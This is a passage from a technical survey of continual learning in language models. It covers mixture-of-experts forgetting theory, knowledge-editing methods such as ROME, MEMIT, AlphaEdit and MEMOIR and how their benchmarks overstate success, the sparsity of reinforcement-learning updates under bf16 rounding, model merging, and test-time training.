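Isolation would be easy if every task could have its own expert. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where some tasks must share an expert. In its model, each task is a linear regression problem drawn at random from a fixed pool, so the same task can recur. A router sends each whole task to one expert, which makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the new data.

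When experts sufficiently outnumber tasks, each expert eventually specializes in one task and stops changing, and the average forgetting over all past tasks shrinks towards zero. With fewer experts than tasks, an expert has to learn several tasks and keeps changing as they arrive. This does little harm if the tasks fall into groups of similar ones and there are enough experts for each group to have its own. For K groups, the proof requires on the order of K ln K experts, presumably so that the random assignments at the start give every group at least one. The remaining forgetting depends on the squared distance between tasks in the same group.

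Adding experts beyond that number brings no further benefit in this model and makes the system take longer to settle. The router also has to stop learning at some point, because otherwise its scores for different experts gradually converge and it starts sending tasks to the wrong ones. In a simulation with six tasks in three groups, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning and oscillated widely when it didn't.

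The proof doesn't cover the hardest case, in which there are more groups of dissimilar tasks than experts. At least one expert must then learn tasks from different groups, and in the formula for a single expert, forgetting grows with the distance between tasks. The model also has no attention layers and no earlier layers whose outputs could drift, so its near-zero forgetting is a best case for real networks.

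Memory layers delay the shortage because they have so many small parts. A million slots could hold 2,000 facts without any sharing at 500 slots per fact, or 40,000 at 25 slots per fact. These aren't hard limits, because facts can share slots without necessarily conflicting. But Lin and colleagues tested no more than 1,000 facts, and it isn't known how the method performs once the table becomes crowded.

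## Can one fact be changed in the place where it is stored?

Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a trained model, such as who runs a company, by rewriting one or a few weight matrices. A single edit usually works, at least when the question resembles the sentence used to make the edit. But the model often can't use the new fact as a step in answering other questions, and thousands of edits to the same matrices can destroy the model. Editing the layer that stored the fact, rather than another layer, seems to matter very little.

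### Writing one key and one value

The second matrix W in a feed-forward block turns the block's intermediate activations k into its output v = Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats k as a key and v as a value. When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value supplies stored information about it, such as its location in Seattle. All the associations share one matrix, whereas a memory layer has separate slots for its values.

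ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first finds a key k\* and a value v\* for the new fact. The key is the activation at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. To find the value, ROME keeps the weights fixed and searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" for the Space Needle's location. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

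ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that gives exactly Ŵk\* = v\* and otherwise fits the old associations as well as possible. If the columns of K and V are the old keys and values, this means minimizing ‖ŴK − V‖². The solution takes three steps:

1. Assume that the original matrix was already the best fit, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. Add the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ. At the minimum, ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
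3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. This gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ.

Solving for Ŵ, and choosing Λ to satisfy the constraint, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is a column vector times a row vector, like a rank-1 adapter. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so ROME estimates their uncentered covariance, C, from Wikipedia text.

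The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key k, the output moves by the intended change multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Suppose keys have only two entries, ordinary text uses the first far more strongly than the second, and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The edited key is (1, 1):

| Key | Share of the edit it receives without C | Share with C |
|---|---|---|
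| (1, 1), the edited subject | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0), ordinary text | 50% | 1% |
| (1, 0.5), the same subject in other words | 75% | 50% |

The covariance term steers the change towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses, much as TF-IDF picks out the specific slots of a memory layer. As the last row shows, this can weaken the edit for a rewording that changes the key in one of those directions.

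Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled. They edited GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, separately for each of 7,500 statements. The edited model preferred the new answer for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, it still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but it reached 87.9% on the paraphrases and only 40.4% on the questions about similar subjects.

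### Editing many facts

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Its first description, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), reports that it handles 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. If K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, the change to a matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the gap between the values the matrix should return and those it returns now. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly the edit protects old associations (*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, 2026). MEMIT therefore balances preserving old facts against storing new ones, whereas ROME makes the matrix return the new value exactly. Both methods need separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", because the two sentences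 have different subjects and so different keys.

AlphaEdit replaces this balance with a projection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. They keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, meaning directions that none of the sampled keys use, and build a matrix P that projects onto them. Since PK₀ = 0, the edited matrix gives

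(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

As in gradient projection, every sampled key would return exactly the same value as before if the update used only directions with zero eigenvalues. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely zero, so AlphaEdit treats any below 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. It also covers only directions that appear in the sample. AlphaEdit does not guarantee that earlier edits are preserved, but it adds a penalty for disturbing them.

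Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and with MEMIT. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 98.9% of the edits with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On questions about similar subjects, the unedited model scored 89.5%. The score fell to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so AlphaEdit's projection helped but left many related facts unprotected.

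### Does the location matter?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They ran the model on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal activation from the first run. If this brings back the right answer, the restored activation presumably carries the fact. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the strongest early effect came from middle layers at the subject's last token. ROME edits also worked best there on average.

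Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already answered correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits to layers 4 to 9 changed many facts even though tracing had placed them outside those layers.

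They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrases, similar subjects, other editing methods and a second model.

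This refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, but not the claims that editing a few layers can work or that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a forward pass. Tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, which is still the best position for ROME edits on average. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute.

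Later editing methods fit this suggestion. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually change layers 4 to 8, while the more recent MEMOIR works near the end of the network, and all three make single edits reliably. This is only indirect evidence, because MEMOIR differs from the other two in many other ways.

### How thousands of edits add up

Small side effects accumulate over many edits. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated output by 1% of the size of a typical edit. After 7,000 edits, the total movement is about 84% of the size of a typical edit if the movements point in random directions, since √7,000 is about 84. If they all point the same way, the total is 70 times the size of a typical edit.

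*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports early tests that edited GPT-J one fact at a time. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT, although with ROME the model forgot almost three times as many of the earlier edits as it did with MEMIT.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, extended such tests to 15,000 edits. They used three scores from 0 to 1. Reliability measures performance on the edited questions, generalization on rephrased versions, and locality on unrelated questions. The average gives all three equal weight. These are their results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, a set of short factual questions:

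| Method | Average after 1 edit | Average after 1,000 | Average after 7,000 | Reliability after 7,000 | Generalization after 7,000 | Locality after 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

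The three methods that survive leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores each edit in a codebook as a key and a value. When a query is close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces an activation with the stored value. WISE edits a copy of a layer and uses a router to choose between the original and the copy.

The average overstates how well GRACE works. Fang and colleagues found that unedited Llama 3 already scores about 0.37 on the ZsRE questions and 0.36 on their rephrasings. If the same holds here, a method that did nothing would average about 0.58, and GRACE's generalization score of 0.31 would mean that its edits did not help the model answer rephrased questions.

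### MEMOIR's separate memory

MEMOIR adds a second matrix W_m beside the down-projection W₀ of one feed-forward block. It starts at zero, and only this matrix trains. The block's output becomes

W₀a + W_m(M(a) ⊙ a)

where a is the vector of activations entering the matrix and M(a) is a mask computed from the prompt. MEMOIR averages the activations over the prompt's tokens, subtracts their usual values on 100 unrelated prompts, and selects the 4,096 largest of 14,336. A fixed random shuffle then assigns these positions to columns of W_m, which moves training away from the most influential activations. Only the selected columns receive a gradient. Similar prompts have similar activations, so a paraphrase selects many of the same columns.

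The masks overlap considerably. Two random selections of this size would share 29% of their columns on average. Performance on the first 100 edits still stayed near 0.90 after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.71 for AlphaEdit.

Much of MEMOIR's protection for unrelated questions comes from checking whether a prompt resembles an earlier edit. MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit and compares each new prompt's mask with all of them. If the best match shares at least 40% of its columns, MEMOIR applies that edit's mask. Otherwise it turns the memory off, and the model behaves exactly as it did before editing. When Wang and colleagues removed this check, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68, while reliability stayed at 0.94. The check works much like a router for separate adapters, and it can fail in the same way if it picks the wrong edit.

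### Normalization over long sequences

Edits to the original weights don't always end in collapse. In *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B still answered 86% of the edited ZsRE questions correctly after 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit. The researchers edited 100 facts at a time, in 200 updates, whereas Wang and colleagues made a separate update for every fact. Batching probably explains much of the difference between the two results, but it doesn't explain all of the variation between tests, because Mistral 7B scored zero with AlphaEdit under the same conditions.

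Ma and colleagues noticed that the editors that lasted longest share a step they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, such an editor computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It then normalizes this gradient, using a running mean and standard deviation of the gradients from all the edits so far. A regression that penalizes large changes turns the normalized gradients into a weight update.

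Subtracting the mean removes the component that all the edits share, which would otherwise add up from one edit to the next. In measurements, successive updates became nearly perpendicular and their size stayed bounded. Earlier edits also helped later ones by improving the editor's estimates of the mean and spread. The proof that this continues indefinitely assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly.

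The editor StableEdit adds a few practice edits at the start and removes correlations between the gradient's entries. In its developers' tests, Llama 3 8B scored 72% on the edited questions and 67% on rephrasings after 500,000 edits. They also ran StableEdit for up to 2 million edits on another dataset.

Without normalization, StableEdit apparently taught Mistral 7B nothing, perhaps because the updates were then too small. The model scored 39.13% on edited questions, compared with 78.9% with normalization and 39.14% before any editing, and its other scores were also almost the same as before editing. The paper calls the drop from 78.9% a collapse, but retuning the size of the updates would have been a better test of whether normalization prevents damage.

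### GLIME and the value of old data

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) presents GLIME, which edits five feed-forward layers by ordinary gradient descent with three additions. The method repeats a few earlier edits at each step, projects the gradient away from directions that earlier updates used, and trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones on unrelated prompts.

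In a run of 5,000 single edits on ZsRE, AlphaEdit's performance fell sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's stayed much more stable. On a second dataset, MQuAKE, the full GLIME method answered 83.0% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 80.0% without the projection and 65.7% without the repeated edits. Removing the preference training hardly changed the full method's score, but it cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts from 63.3% to 1.4%. Most of the benefit thus came from what the model trained on rather than from restricting the update's direction. Mixing in old data had a similarly strong effect in Chu and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of experts.

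### Why benchmark scores overstate success

Many tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of an answer before it predicts each next token. A model that gets only the first of three tokens wrong can still score two out of three, although in real use that error would usually spoil the whole answer. Jung and colleagues scored the same edited models with teacher forcing and with the model writing the answer unaided. On MQuAKE, AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 0.912 with teacher forcing to 0.604 without it for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.986 to 0.201 for Qwen2.5 7B. GLIME's reliability fell from 0.937 to 0.830 on Llama.

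The CounterFact score is also lenient, because it requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1% passes, even if it would write something else.

Tests on unrelated questions can also miss damage. In one ZsRE example, the edit changes which network aired a German science programme, and the unrelated question is when an English version of *Dragon Ball Super* comes out. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE is insensitive to damage because it tests such unrelated questions, while an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects. The near-perfect locality in the MEMOIR table is therefore weak evidence that answers about similar programmes stayed the same.

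Some scores on unrelated questions even rise after editing. In the 500,000-edit run on Llama 3, StableEdit raised one such score from 39% to 54%. The edits probably taught the model the benchmark's style of answer, which could hide a loss of knowledge.

Changing the form of the question can make an edit fail. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) edited several facts about the same subject and then asked for them as instructions. They partly blame the covariance term, because C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between keys in rarely used directions, as in the last row of the two-entry example. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the resulting shift in the layer's output from about 26 to 17, below the limit of about 23 that the edited answers could tolerate.

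The RoSE method makes this replacement and trains on several phrasings. For Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy on instructions was 86.7%, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on unrelated facts was almost the same, which suggests that keys for different subjects overlap too little for C to be essential. However, RoSE needs all the new facts about a subject at once, so the result may not hold for long sequences of edits.

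Questions that combine an edited fact with another are harder still. For example, after an edit changes who runs a company, a user might ask where the company's head was born. Llama 3.1 answered 18.4% of such multi-step questions correctly when edited with GLIME and 7.9% when edited with AlphaEdit.

Specialist knowledge is hard to correct even with a single edit. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited models to correct their wrong answers to medical exam questions. Most methods corrected fewer than half, although success rates on general benchmarks had been above 90%. On one of the two exams, ROME corrected 33% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, and the edited model correctly answered 30% of related questions about new clinical cases. It kept only 62% of the answers it had previously got right. Some of this loss is probably noise, since GRACE, which leaves the model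 unchanged unless a query matches a stored edit, kept only 81%.

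## Does reinforcement learning change only a small part of the network?

In the 16-bit format in which most large models run, reinforcement learning usually leaves between a third and nine tenths of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. Much of this sparsity comes from updates so small that rounding hides them. The visible changes tend to occur in the same places from run to run, but nobody has shown that the other weights play no part in learning.

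### Counting the changed weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared the weights of public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning category included preference methods such as DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Even after more than 8,000 training steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

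Every layer changed to a similar degree, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The change to each matrix had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse matrix can easily have full rank (the identity matrix has only one non-zero entry per row). A very weak direction also adds as much to the rank as a strong one, so the result is compatible with the finding that rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

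These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, which is a large change for a very small weight. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share in the model at the top of their range drops from 96% to 72%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoided this problem by using a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which is equivalent to checking whether the stored bf16 values are identical. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more of the network unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, but the part it changed was often not small.

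How much of the network changes seems to depend more on the type of training data than on whether the method is reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). However, some of these comparisons used public models, so settings such as the learning rate may also have differed.

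### How rounding hides the changes

Miahi and Belilovsky use rounding to explain why dense gradients change few bf16 weights. Adam's typical step is about the size of the learning rate, and bf16 rounds away steps smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size.

A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.02/256, or 0.00008, to change its bf16 value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction. If the steps went in random directions, it would take nearly 700, because the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. (For a weight that starts on a bf16 value, the exact distance is 0.00006, or 20 steps in the same direction, because the gaps between bf16 values are constant between powers of two.)

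At this learning rate, a single typical step can visibly change only weights smaller than about 0.0008. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, about 99% per step, partly because successive gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel out.

The optimizer's float32 copy accumulates updates too small to change the bf16 weights used in forward passes, so a weight can drift for dozens of steps before its bf16 value changes. This is why 99% of the bf16 weights can stay the same at each step while a much larger share changes over a whole run.

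Two experiments support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues found no sparsity in a run entirely in float32, which performed equally well. However, in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so the rates that work are also small enough for rounding to hide most changes.

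The share of weights that change also depends on the optimizer. *Do We Need Adam* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 10% of the weights, while SGD changed only 0.01% and performed competitively. Many of the measurable changes that Adam makes may therefore be unnecessary. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so only the weights with the largest gradients move far enough to register.

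### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights could match full training. They trained all of a model's weights, recorded which ones changed, then went back to the starting point and trained again with the others frozen. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a method that samples answers from the current model and rewards individual steps. The retrained models did slightly better than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. After retraining, 94.0% of the weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME were within 0.00001 of their values in the fully trained model.

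Most of that agreement is automatic, because a weight that didn't change in the original run and was frozen in the second has the same value in both. The released versions of these two kinds of model had about 80% of their weights unchanged. If the same was true here, only about 60% to 70% of the trained weights ended up within the tolerance.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the models as 100% identical at a tolerance of 0.0001. But the peak learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. They don't report how many of the untrained model's weights are also within 0.0001 of the finished model's. If nearly all are, the untrained model would pass the same test. The tolerance is also wider than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values for any weight below about 0.016 in magnitude. More than half the weights in Qwen2.5-7B are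 that small, so two copies could differ by one bf16 step in most of their weights and still count as identical.

There is a simpler reason to expect a close copy. If a weight's bf16 value never changes during the original run, freezing that weight leaves every forward pass, and therefore every gradient, exactly as it was. The two runs can then differ only through randomness and through weights that changed temporarily and then returned to their original values, which made up about 8% of the network in a PRIME run. The experiment confirms that the frozen weights had little influence on the bf16 model, but the result would have been much the same if rounding alone had determined which weights changed.

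This mask also has no direct practical use, since finding it requires the full training run that it is supposed to replace. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tried to choose the weights in advance. They rely on a bound for the expected gradient of weight i,

|gᵢ| ≤ s√Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information and s depends on the training signal. In reinforcement learning, s is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. If the model's outputs barely respond to a weight, no reward can give that weight a large gradient.

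One study measured each weight's Fisher information, Fᵢ, in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights before any training, then trained only the highest-scoring weights on mathematics problems. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random masks of the same size did clearly worse, but they usually need much higher learning rates, so the size of the gap may depend on tuning. The study did not measure forgetting, which is an important omission because TaLoS freezes weights with high Fisher information to prevent interference.

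### Where the visible changes fall

If only rounding and chance decided which weights changed, the changed weights in separate runs would overlap no more than expected from the runs' sparsity and the sizes of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight base, with different data and algorithms. They divided the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. In the query matrix of one middle layer, this ratio averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance.

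A chance value of 0.43 corresponds to two runs that each change about 60% of the matrix and would have 36% of it in common by chance. An overlap of 0.58 means they have about 44% in common, which is a real but moderate effect. The changes also form stripes along particular rows or columns instead of being scattered at random.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory:

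1. **Small changes in output.** The model trains on its own answers and makes the better ones more likely, so each step changes its outputs only slightly. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between old and new outputs is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix. If the divergence is at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the update uses, then the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ).
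2. **The shape of the pretrained weights.** The theory holds that small updates avoid each matrix's principal directions, meaning its strongest singular directions, and go where the outputs are less sensitive. The sine of the angle by which the principal directions rotate is at most the strength of the update divided by the gap between the singular values inside and outside the principal group. With a strength of 0.1 and a gap of 2, they rotate by less than 3 degrees.
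3. **Rounding.** The bf16 format hides the smallest changes, so a mild preference for some weights looks like a sharp division between changed and unchanged ones.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts this explanation for the roughly 99% sparsity it reports.

Both bounds limit the size of an update and how far it can rotate the principal directions, and they would apply equally to supervised fine-tuning with small enough steps. Neither proves that reinforcement learning prefers insensitive directions, which the theory requires. The evidence for that preference comes from measurements, in which reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

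Zhu and colleagues used "principal weights" as a stand-in for sensitive weights, because measuring sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation. To find them, they rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest singular directions and picked the largest entries in the result. Visible changes fell on these weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often. But principal weights also tend to be large, and bf16 hides more of the movement in large weights. Zhu and colleagues note that most of the principal weights that did visibly change were small.

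They also tried to show that the pretrained weights cause the pattern. In two layers of a 4-billion-weight model, they rotated some of the attention matrices without changing the model's outputs, and in one of those layers they also shuffled the attention heads. After training, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with those from the original run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in untouched layers stayed high. But rotation also changes which weights are small, and shuffling moves the small weights to new positions. The rounding account therefore predicts the same result, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

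### Training with and without the principal weights

A more useful test is to restrict training itself. Zhu and colleagues applied several masks to the 1.5-billion-weight model and measured its average score on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
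| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score in both measurements, about 1.5 points below training the other half. This fits the theory, but it may only mean that the principal weights learn more slowly. In that run, the model's outputs drifted from the original model's more slowly than in the other runs, as they would if rounding hid more of the weight changes, and its score was still rising at 500 steps. Repeating the run with a higher learning rate would have been a good check. The random mask also covered more weights than the principal mask, so there is no random control of the same size.

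Supervised methods that target principal directions don't seem to help in reinforcement learning. PiSSA, for example, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and training with it often collapsed at higher learning rates.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works through weights in insensitive directions. This is in some tension with the Fisher experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues obtained nearly all of the improvement from the 5% of weights to which the outputs were most sensitive. Both could be right about different things. With Adam, visible changes show where a step is large relative to the weight, so they are more likely in small weights. The improvement may still come mainly from a few sensitive weights, even if most of the visible changes are elsewhere.

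### What the hidden changes can do

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the apparently unchanged weights matter. Gao and Gao trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. After one optimizer step, the float32 copy's accuracy on 64 puzzles had risen from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. Such a large jump from one step probably reflects something simple, such as a better answer format, but most of it clearly came from weight changes too small to show up in bf16.

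Changes hidden in the float32 copy can also do harm. In ordinary training, the bf16 copy generates the answers that are rewarded, so training never tests the extra precision in the float32 copy. Gao and Gao found that the two copies could come to perform very differently. At one point in a run on programming problems, the bf16 copy scored 59.8% and the float32 copy 9.1%. Of the nine runs in which they checked both copies, five had a gap of at least 12 points at some stage, and two still had one at the end.

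One proposal is to round weights at random, with the nearer value more likely. If a float32 weight lies a quarter of the way from one bf16 value to the next, it rounds up a quarter of the time, so the result is correct on average and small changes have an immediate effect. Combined with computing the loss on the same rounded copy that generates the answers, this improved the final score by more than one point in 18 of 25 paired runs, and by 6.1 points on average. It made one task worse (52% against 67%) because the model quickly settled on answering without reasoning. The delay caused by ordinary rounding had apparently been useful on that task.

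It is well established that the visible changes are sparse and patterned. In a model that runs in bf16, they also account for the whole change in behaviour, since the other weights are unchanged. This doesn't show that updates to the other weights would have been useless, or that a developer could have frozen them without knowing in advance which ones they were. Sparsity alone also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, although Mukherjee and colleagues suggest it might.

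### Merging separately trained models

Sparse changes might be expected to combine well, because two models that change different weights have less to disagree about. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found the opposite. They merged pairs of public models that shared a starting point, without any further training. These are the results of averaging the weights of two 7-billion-weight models, tested on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH):

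| Pair | Benchmark | Shared base model | Average score of the two models | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 86.0% | 89.1% | 82.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH | 71.5% | 76.3% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GSM8K | 86.0% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | MATH | 71.5% | 58.5% | 71.9% |

All three merged pairs of 7-billion-weight reinforcement learning models fell below the base model on both benchmarks. Averaging two models halves the changes that only one of them made, which could explain losing some of the improvement but can't easily explain scoring below the base model. One model in the supervised pair had dropped to 45.5% on MATH, so the pair's gain from merging only brought the score back to the base model's level. Merging a supervised pair of 1.5-billion-weight models raised the GSM8K score by 1.8 points and lowered the MATH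 score by 3.7.

Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from averaging separately trained reinforcement learning models to the directions of their weight changes, which were nearly perpendicular. They describe the changes as separate shortcuts that averaging breaks. But by the first-order formula, perpendicular changes don't necessarily interfere, and two sparse updates in billions of dimensions will usually be close to perpendicular anyway. Direct conflict isn't a sufficient explanation either. A mathematics model and a programming model changed only 1.9% of the network's weights in opposite directions, yet averaging them reduced the score on a programming benchmark to 15.2%, from the programming model's 36.6%.

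Some of the losses may also come from answer formats. The programming model solved 57% of the MATH problems but only 5% of the much easier GSM8K problems, so the grader probably failed to recognize many of its answers.

When the two models moved a weight in opposite directions, the paper's own merging method keeps the change from the more sensitive model, as judged by Fisher information. It also drops some of the small changes that only one model made and enlarges the rest to compensate. For the pair in the table, the merged model scored 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. These scores are much better than those from plain averaging but below the average of the two original models, and the MATH score is slightly below that of the base model, which had received no reinforcement learning.

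## Which weights can a model update while it is in use?

In most current designs, a model in use updates some of its feed-forward layers or a separate memory module, then discards the changes at the end of the document. Lasting updates are harder because errors accumulate and there is seldom time to test each new version. The company Cursor updates a coding model from its users' reactions, but it trains all the weights on large batches and tests each version before release.

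### Why learning in use is harder

In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer can shuffle the data, average each gradient over many examples and discard a version that turns out badly. A model learning from a conversation gets a little text at a time, mostly about one subject. Its gradients then tend to point the same way and add up instead of cancelling, which moves the weights further in directions that may matter to abilities the model already has.

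Nothing in a conversation marks where one task ends and the next begins, so a method with one mask or adapter per task has no signal for when to switch. Sparse memory finetuning avoids this by choosing new slots for every batch. The user is also waiting for an answer, which leaves no time to test each update on a full set of benchmarks, since that takes much longer than the update itself. There may also be no correct answers to learn from. A language model can at least train on predicting the next token of the text it reads, but an image classifier in use has only its own predictions to train on.

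### Training on the text while reading it

Test-time training means training a model on the particular input it has to handle. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use it to replace long-range attention. With full attention, every new token looks back at all the earlier ones, so each token costs more as the text grows. Their method, TTT-E2E, limits attention to the last 8,000 tokens or so and stores older text in the weights:

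1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens with its current weights, predicting each token from those before it.
2. It averages the prediction loss over these tokens and computes the gradient for the trainable layers.
3. It takes one step, W ← W − η∇L(W), and reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.
4. At the end of the text, it answers with the weights it has reached. If the answer runs past 1,000 tokens, the model trains on its own answer too.

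A text of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 steps of roughly 1,000 tokens each. Larger batches made predictions clearly worse, while smaller ones used the hardware poorly and made training unstable.

These updates help only if the starting weights suit them. Ordinary pretraining minimizes the loss of a model whose weights stay fixed while it reads a text. TTT-E2E instead makes the same updates on every training text and adjusts the starting weights to minimize the average loss over the text as the weights change. In a toy model without attention, updates from ordinary starting weights barely helped, but with starting weights trained this way, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

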